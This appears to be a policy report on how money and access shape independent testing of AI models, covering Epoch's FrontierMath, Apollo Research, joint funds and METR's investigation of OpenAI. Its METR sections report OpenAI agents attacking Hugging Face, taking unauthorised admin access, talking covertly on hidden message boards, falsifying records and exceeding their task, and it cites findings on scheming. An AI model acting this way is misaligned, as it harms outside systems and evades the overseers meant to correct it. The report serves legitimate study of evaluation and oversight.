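Held-out sets also cannot protect against answers that are already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem did not know about the preprint.

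To test an unreleased or closed model, an evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test that avoided this problem. The think tank AVERI ran unused questions from a safety benchmark on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. Google and AVERI approved the code in advance, and the questions and the model went in encrypted. Google could not read the questions during the run, AVERI could not copy the model, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

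### Why Epoch's score for o3 was lower

Epoch published its own result for o3 on 18 April 2025. The model scored about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), well under half of what OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work. It may have given the model more computing power for each problem. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

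The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included those 180 and o3 had failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored about 15%. The rest of the gap most likely comes from computing power or the scaffold. The o3 that OpenAI released in April was also a different version from the one it tested in December, and used less computing power.

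OpenAI's announcement had included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch did not know exactly what the higher scores meant, but he was fairly sure the public could not get that level of performance from the model. The headline figure was therefore a poor guide to what customers would get, but the gap is only weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

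Epoch also published a figure that embarrassed the benchmark's sponsor. The contract had preserved Epoch's right to do so, which was one of the better features of an otherwise badly handled deal.

FrontierMath's largest known flaw was errors in its problems, which had little to do with who paid for it. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, because 42% of the full set contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. At least one earlier error had worked against OpenAI. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grader had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem, and only OpenAI's models gained from the correction. An agency that relied on a benchmark would need to check for ordinary mistakes as well as conflicts of interest, which get more attention.

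### Epoch's practice since then

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without waiting to be asked. In 2025, xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch disclosed both, signed no confidentiality agreement, and kept the right to publish the results however the model performed. It reported that Grok 4 solved only 2% of the Tier 4 problems.

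xAI still had some influence on the test, because Epoch followed its recommendation to limit the length of the model's answers in Tier 4. Connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally counted those problems as failures, so the score may have been slightly too low. Epoch published these choices, so readers can judge them.

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from donors. Coefficient Giving alone has granted it about $48 million since 2022, almost half of it in October 2026. Epoch's *Funders* lists the exact amounts of these grants but not the fees that companies paid. OpenAI's work with Epoch in 2026 included an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking solutions to open problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned model evaluations, and Anthropic has commissioned a small benchmark pilot. Epoch has also worked for investment firms, the European AI Office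 and the British government.

Epoch says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidise the companies. It puts any profit into its public research. It also holds some AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that these would gain most in the scenarios where its work matters most. The shares are a sensible hedge, but they give an organisation that measures AI progress a small financial interest in that progress.

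### A benchmark the sponsors do not own

First Proof, another mathematics benchmark, has taken company money on different terms. Its organisers asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering testing, and received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues write in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that the money helps pay for writing the problems and assessing the answers, including a modest research grant for each referee, and that none of it goes to the editors or directors.

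The ten problems came from mathematicians' unpublished research. These mathematicians promised not to work or consult for AI companies between March and September 2026. They could try their problems on AI models beforehand only through services that kept no record of the questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had no such option, so they could not try it, although it was one of the four systems in the final test.

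First Proof ran all the tests itself, on publicly available models. It gave each set of answers an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees would not know which system had produced it. Afterwards it published the problems, the answers, the referees' reports and the logs.

These rules would have prevented most of what went wrong with FrontierMath, but they have drawbacks. Abouzaid and colleagues needed 30 referees for ten problems, and the problems were of little use for testing later models once they were public. FrontierMath's problems can be reused for years because they stay secret and a computer can check the answers. However, someone has to keep them secret, and a sponsor that owns the problems is an awkward choice for that job.

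### Money through joint funds

A joint fund puts an intermediary between companies and evaluators. If the intermediary is independent, no company can choose its own evaluator or punish an evaluator by withholding the next grant.

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did Jaan Tallinn and three philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped set up the fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says that a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund independently.

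That arrangement ended in 2025. Meridian announced in June that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund lost its clearest firewall as a result, though the companies do not appear to have planned this. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, and it can now decide which problems qualify.

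In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one basic outside audit costs roughly that much. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI, all of which evaluate AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes "a rigorous review process" that covered more than 100 proposals. It does not name the reviewers or specify whether member companies could see or veto proposals. The fund invited the proposals in late 2024, when Meridian managed it, and its management changed partway through the grant round.

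Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says the fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model could help someone carry out dangerous work with viruses. If a verification agency adopted the test, four of the companies it oversaw would have helped pay for it. The test might still be the best available, but the agency should find out who chose the questions before deciding what score is too dangerous.

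The Alignment Project is a government programme, run by UK AISI, that funds research on how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million, and Amazon Web Services and Anthropic offered computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A further £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, brought the total to £27 million.

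More than 800 applicants competed in the first round. UK AISI assessed every application and shortlisted 101, then helped those applicants improve their plans. Outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals, and 60 won grants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants can reach £1 million, and sometimes more. UK AISI's public accounts of the process mention neither a company veto nor a rule against one.

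Companies could have more influence over the programme's direction than over individual grants. UK AISI says a panel of expert advisers will guide the research focus. Among the advisers, Sydney Levine is listed as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants. The advisers may have had no part in choosing the winners. Publishing who withdrew from which decisions would be an easy way to reassure outsiders.

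The programme is still better protected from company influence than the AI Safety Fund, because a public body with its own budget selects the grants and companies provide a minority of the cash it has itemised. UK AISI's own position is more awkward, because it tests OpenAI's models while accepting OpenAI's money for its grant programme. The grants go to other researchers and do not pay the testers' salaries. But if OpenAI objected to a test report, UK AISI would know that a large contribution to one of its programmes might be at stake.

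### Apollo Research: evaluation as a business

Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It worked with OpenAI to test the o1 model before release and says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. A job advertisement described testing campaigns every couple of weeks.

Apollo started as a non-profit project and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said that the market for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to serve it. Philanthropy still pays for Apollo's governance work and some of its research. Apollo has not published what it charges AI companies or what its contracts allow them to keep confidential.

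Investors now have a stake in Apollo's success. The firm 50Y led its first funding round, which also included Macroscopic Ventures, an early backer of Anthropic, whose models Apollo tests. Apollo has also had commercial relationships with developers and received a grant from the AI companies' joint fund.

Apollo also plans to sell software that monitors AI coding agents, starting with companies that build or use the most advanced ones. It might therefore test a developer's models while trying to sell that developer software, which could make it reluctant to offend a large customer. But Apollo also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of AI agents, because it is likely to sell more monitoring software if they look more worrying.

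To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about the risks of advanced AI, is the first to hold the seat. If the board grows to six, it will have two such seats. With a third of the votes, these directors can object to a decision but can't block it. The safeguard would be stronger if they could veto contract terms or a decision to suppress a report.

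Apollo published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme when their instructions and surroundings give them a reason to. This is its best-known finding and was unwelcome to its partners, so commercial evaluators can evidently publish bad news. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often a client's preferences affect what evaluators agree to test, because they do not see the projects that an evaluator turned down or never proposed.

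### Free model use is a gift too

Testing uses a lot of computing power. Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens on each FrontierMath problem, ten times its limit before November 2025, because newer models kept running out. A run that used the full allowance on all 290 problems would take 290 million tokens and cost $14,500 at an illustrative price of $50 per million. Ten such runs, to measure how much the score varies by chance, would cost $145,000, enough to pay a researcher for a year.

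Free credits remove most of that cost. The company pays only for the electricity and the use of its machines, which is less than the retail price the evaluator would pay. The company also gets more thorough tests of its models and avoids appearing to put an evaluator on its payroll.

For these reasons, some evaluators, such as METR, accept credits but not cash. A reasonable argument for the distinction is that credits can't be spent on expenses such as rent, and an evaluator that uses them only to test the donor's model gains little for itself.

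The argument is weaker when the evaluator can use the credits for its other research. The credits then replace money it would have spent anyway, and losing them would hurt it much as losing a grant would. If a company gave an evaluator $145,000 in credits for general use, the evaluator would have almost as much freedom to hire as if it had received a cheque for that amount. Evaluators could make such gifts easier to judge by publishing the credits' retail value and permitted uses.

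### Should the tested company pay?

The usual argument for having AI companies pay evaluators is an analogy with financial audit, where companies pay accountants to check their books. Developers profit from their models and create the risks, so it seems fair for them to pay for the tests. Philanthropic money is limited, and a dollar spent on checking a company worth more than a trillion dollars can't go to research that no company would fund. Fees also grow with the number of models that need testing, while grants may not.

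AI evaluation lacks some of what makes financial audits useful. A listed company must have its accounts audited, and its auditors must follow professional standards that the company did not write. AI companies can usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation. They can also choose the evaluator, agree on the questions, and limit what it may publish. An evaluator known for harsh reports might get fewer contracts, and the companies would not have to explain why.

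Having several clients only partly protects an evaluator from pressure to be lenient. If one of five equal clients left in anger, the evaluator would lose 20% of its fees, which it could probably survive. But if all five preferred lenient testers, it would have the same reason to be lenient with each of them. Researchers have run experiments in other industries to test whether changing who pays and chooses the auditor changes the findings.

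The worst of these problems arise when the tested company chooses the tester and controls publication, but a company can pay for an evaluation without doing either. Companies paid Epoch both for FrontierMath, under a 2024 contract, and for the xAI evaluation a year later. Under the FrontierMath contract, the sponsor stayed anonymous and received most of the answers. The xAI arrangement let Epoch publish a very poor score with the payment disclosed beside it. Terms like xAI's are worth having now, even though the company can still choose another evaluator next time.

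## Can a company influence an evaluator it does not pay?

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still needs access, and the terms of that access give the company influence over the evaluator. METR's investigation of OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows this in unusual detail, because METR published the terms and its doubts about how they had affected the report.

### How access becomes leverage

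An evaluator that wants to measure how often a company's newest AI agents deceive their users needs the company's permission to test them before release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but it decides which groups get them. Other evaluators can test a model as ordinary customers after release, but they cannot test the models that the company keeps for its own use.

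The company then decides what the evaluator will see, and the amount it shares can affect the findings even if nobody hides anything. If 2% of the agents' records contain a deception and the company hands over 50 records at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them does. With 300 records, the chance falls to about 0.2%. An evaluator that received 50 records could therefore honestly report that it had found no deception. If the company's staff picked the records, they might also leave out ones showing problems they had not thought to look for. A short visit has a similar effect, because the evaluator will answer the questions it has time for and leave the harder ones.

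Before publication, the company may want to approve the text, remove confidential details or delay the report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means the public may first hear of a problem when the company can say it has fixed it.

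After an evaluation, the company decides whether to invite the evaluator back, so an unpaid evaluator can worry about losing that invitation much as a paid one worries about its next contract.

The company's power over an evaluator is limited because the company usually wants something from the evaluator too. A report from a respected evaluator makes the company's safety claims more believable, and a public falling-out would make people ask what the company was hiding.

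### What METR and OpenAI agreed

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a hacking test joined in an attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on an independent investigation. METR's Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk worked on it with Redwood's Greenblatt, who was a contractor for METR. METR published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

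OpenAI paid nothing for the work, but it gave the team free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, whether they tried to hide it, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair because many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, but a "yes" would also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

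Several important subjects were out of scope. The team did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The agents' records support that end date for the attacks on Hugging Face. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Investigators free to choose the dates would probably have wanted to study this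 earlier and later activity too.

Just before the agreement, METR published a list of what it thought a full investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) summarised the list, which is useful to compare with the agreement.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
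| Complete records of the incident, or the means to recreate it | About 1,300 agent records and a copy of the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

Not all of the gaps count against OpenAI, because METR had also said that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI gave a reasonable explanation for the biggest gap, saying that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

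An evaluator can have some leverage of its own, as METR's access to the records shows. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 records, including some from the first set. METR estimated that the agents in the final collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI may have wanted a better report, but it also knew that if it refused, METR could tell readers what was missing.

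The free credits made METR dependent on OpenAI in a way that more funding could not easily have fixed. The records were too long for three people to read, so the team used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR's donors could perhaps have covered the $400,000 cost. But the team also needed a version of the model without the usual filters on hacking material, and only OpenAI could provide that or raise the team's processing limit, which by the last visit had reached 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team.

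### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. For example, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI said it did this to protect intellectual property.

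METR's main defence was to state at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. This is good practice, and it gives a company a reason not to remove too much. But the statement covers only the conclusions that the team was in a position to draw. The main model's training was out of scope, though it would have mattered to a reader who wanted to know why the agents behaved as they did.

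OpenAI also commented on the rest of the draft, and in response the team made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators wrote in a footnote that they had been aware their work might discourage AI companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said this had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

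The footnote is strong evidence that access can affect what an unpaid evaluator writes, because the evaluators themselves reported the effect. It is much weaker evidence that access changed their findings. Without the earlier drafts, readers cannot tell how much the wording changed. The motive was partly public-spirited, since the team wanted other companies to allow similar investigations. Evaluators can have this kind of conflict of interest even when they have nothing to gain personally, and refusing money does not prevent it.

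OpenAI's comments may have affected the tone of the published findings, but the findings still gave its critics plenty to use. The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but very few held back. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the cases METR found were small tests.

### A good precedent or a restricted audit?

The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was under way, answered their questions and shared more than a thousand unredacted records. No outsider could have reconstructed the agents' reasoning without that help.

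US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data covering only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and why it had limited the period.

The complaint about the week is mostly right. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the records came from the last seven. "Dictated" is a little strong, because METR had proposed versions of six of the seven questions and obtained far more data than OpenAI first offered. But OpenAI set the dates, and METR could not overrule it.

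Blumenthal also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. METR's terms had excluded this sort of broader pattern, but these researchers did not need OpenAI's permission to look at a public website. Such work is a valuable check on a company's account, though it can find only what agents leave in public and cannot show their private reasoning.

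Blumenthal's letter also cited a warning from Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a week after METR's report. Technical changes that affected the model's written reasoning could make it harder to detect misbehaviour or to repeat an investigation like this one. METR's team had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out their motives. If future models leave less of it, evaluators will learn less even when they work on the same terms. A developer might make such a change purely to improve performance, without considering evaluators.

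METR's report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during that week in July. The team had no chance to check whether OpenAI has since brought the problem under control, so the report is poor evidence of that. A verification agency could reasonably rely on it for the agents' behavior that week, provided nobody later cited it on whether the problem was under control.

### Approval and silent withdrawal

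OpenAI had more control over the text in an earlier METR project. In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and modify. OpenAI tested whether someone with bad intentions could retrain the model to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. METR reviewed the test methods under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

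OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight. Their main unresolved disagreement was about what results would have made the model too dangerous by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it would not tell METR what they were. METR could therefore check how OpenAI ran the tests, but METR did not know what results would have counted as failing.

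OpenAI requested one substantial edit. METR's discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the draft confidential, so METR removed the passage. METR disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions had not changed. It still criticised OpenAI for keeping the thresholds secret, so approval evidently did not prevent all criticism. But the removed passage was about the subject on which METR was least satisfied, and readers cannot judge how much it mattered.

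If an evaluator needs the company's approval to publish, its published reports are also hard to interpret as a set. Readers see only the reports the company accepted and might never learn of any it rejected outright.

METR negotiated better terms on this point for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies had to approve the disclosure of non-public evidence, but they did not edit the text. The report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

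The weakness was that a company could withdraw silently. Suppose ten companies join such a study and four have serious safety problems. If two of those four withdraw after seeing their results, the published report will cover eight companies, two with serious problems. The apparent rate falls from 40% to 25%, even though everything in the report is true.

Nobody outside the project can tell whether this happened, because a missing company might have withdrawn, declined to join or never been invited. The right to leave also gives a company some influence over a text it cannot edit, because the evaluator knows the company might withdraw if it dislikes the draft enough. In a study of four companies, one withdrawal would remove a quarter of the sample.

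METR may have had to accept this to get the companies to join, and a report on four of them was far better than none. Naming every company at the start would have solved most of the problem, but some might then have refused to take part.

Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say between reports. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information. Except in official communications, they should avoid broad claims, such as saying that no company is close to having a particular ability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model is considered a mistake, because it helps people work out which models METR does have access to.

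These rules help METR win companies' trust, and it would probably get less access without them. But the rules also prevent some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking freely about what they know. If a company made a misleading public claim, a METR researcher might know it was wrong and be unable to explain why, so METR's silence does not necessarily mean that it agrees.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

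Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the possibility that employees take a risk by doing so.

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR.

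Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said OpenAI had given him the explanation orally, not in writing. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

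Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruitment work and its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with several violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak could have had a duty to speak to METR and still have shared something he should not have. OpenAI could also have enforced a real policy more strictly because it disliked what METR was learning. Only one of the three said the company had cited contact with METR, so the case is weak evidence of a campaign against people who help evaluators.

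Even so, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An employee could doubt parts of Korbak's account and still decide that speaking frankly with an evaluator is not worth the risk. METR would then learn less from the same number of interviews, and it might not notice. OpenAI could reduce this danger by giving staff clear written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, and someone to consult before they share anything they are unsure about.

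In a joint letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

### OpenAI invites METR back

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot of embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. METR kept its access despite its critical report. Its new task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

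This is the best available evidence against the idea that companies shut out evaluators who embarrass them. It is only one case, though, and METR is unusually well known. OpenAI was also under pressure from a senator and the press, so dropping METR that autumn would have looked bad. A smaller evaluator with an equally critical report might have been treated worse, and the public would be less likely to hear about it.

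In September Altman had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the pilot gave them less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but concluded that it did not fulfil the pledge. The evaluators had no legal right to more access, so they could only accept the narrower offer or stay outside.

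The visits vary considerably in length. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written by researchers at several institutions, recommends continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would make it harder for a company to choose a convenient period, which was one of the main complaints about the METR investigation.

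Apollo Research's publication terms with OpenAI are better than those for gpt-oss. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the removal affects what they can check.

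A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it works least well when an employee knows something the company doesn't want to admit.

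Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose owners could sell it to a company it assesses has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it doesn't charge for the work.

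### What refusing money changes

A policy like METR's removes some important kinds of influence. The company cannot cut the evaluator's budget by cancelling a contract, and the evaluator has no sales to protect. Refusing money also makes it easier to reject bad terms. If OpenAI had insisted on removing METR's description of the limits, METR could have withdrawn without losing a fee, while a commercial tester might have needed that fee to pay salaries.

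But money and access are not fully separate. Philanthropists may be more willing to fund an evaluator that has access to the leading companies, so losing that access could eventually reduce donations too. This would apply to Redwood, despite its large grant from Coefficient Giving, as much as to METR. Free credits also remain valuable, especially when they come with special versions of a model that no donor could buy.

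The company still decides who gets access, what they examine, how long they have and which confidential evidence they may publish. Evaluators can push back by negotiating the right to describe these limits, and METR's experience suggests that this works to some extent. METR got more data after it pointed out a gap, and readers of its report can see which questions it was not allowed to investigate, though they still do not have the answers. Only a rule that took some of these decisions away from the company, such as the access conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard or a legal right to inspect, would help evaluators answer those questions.

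## Does the source of funding change what research finds?

In medicine, the source of funding does change what research finds, at least on average. Researchers have measured this sponsorship effect many times by comparing company-funded studies with others. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for tests of frontier AI models. The evidence on AI mostly covers which subjects companies study and how much attention their papers get, and it covers company money far more than philanthropic grants.

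Funding could affect which questions researchers ask, what results they get, or how they describe them. A company might pay for ten honest tests of how well its chatbot writes code and none of how the chatbot affects lonely teenagers. It might pay for a test whose design inflates the chatbot's scores. Or the scores might be accurate, but the summary might overstate them. A verification agency could catch inflated scores by repeating the test, but that would not help with questions researchers had never studied.

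### The sponsorship effect in drug trials

Most clinical trial reports name the funder, and trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to compare. As *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, researchers typically collect the trials of one class of drugs, sort them by funder, and compare the outcomes. The main summary of these comparisons covers more than 8,000 trials.

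That summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers and gives its main findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of company-funded studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50% of independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-funded trials did.

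| Feature | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

The last row concerns whether researchers' conclusions match their results. If they matched in 90% of independent studies, they would match in about 75% of company-funded ones. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions. The evidence on harms was too limited to show much either way.

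Poor methods in company trials do not seem to explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between company trials and others on most standard checks for bias, and company trials were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), suggested two other explanations. Companies may compare their drug with a poor alternative, such as a rival drug at too low a dose, which can favour the sponsor even in a well-run trial. Unfavourable trials may also stay unpublished.

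The 2003 review reported an odds ratio of 4.05, which looks much larger than Cochrane's figure partly because the two use different measures. If 50% of trials without company funding favoured the drug, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 80% of company trials did, compared with 64% on Cochrane's estimate. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. That comparison included no trials without industry money.

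Some of the gap in results between company-sponsored and other drug trials may not come from bias, since manufacturers can choose to fund trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. Cochrane's reviewers wrote that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, a causal claim slightly stronger than a comparison of existing trials can support.

Funding can also affect a study's results and conclusions differently. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. The independent experiments found larger benefits, but 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The industry results may be more modest because a company deciding whether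 to pay for human trials needs to know if the drug works. An AI company deciding whether to let a model run the company's servers has a similar reason to want an accurate test.

### Which questions companies pay for

Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry influences research agendas. Nineteen of them showed that companies tend to favour research on things they can sell, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Food companies, for example, fund more work on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets. Another seven studies used internal documents from tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies. These documents are better evidence of intent because they describe strategies for setting research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and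 protect them from lawsuits.

The remaining ten studies asked researchers about their experience. Researchers who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers' opinions on whether industry should shape research mostly matched whether they accepted its money, which could mean that taking the money had changed their opinions or that sceptics had turned it down.

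In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied which topics AI researchers choose. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and problems, such as "hospital" and "misinformation".

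These keywords matched 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Most of that small gap comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as much as the universities on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. This is unsurprising, since customers notice when a product gives false information. Safety and reliability overall made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

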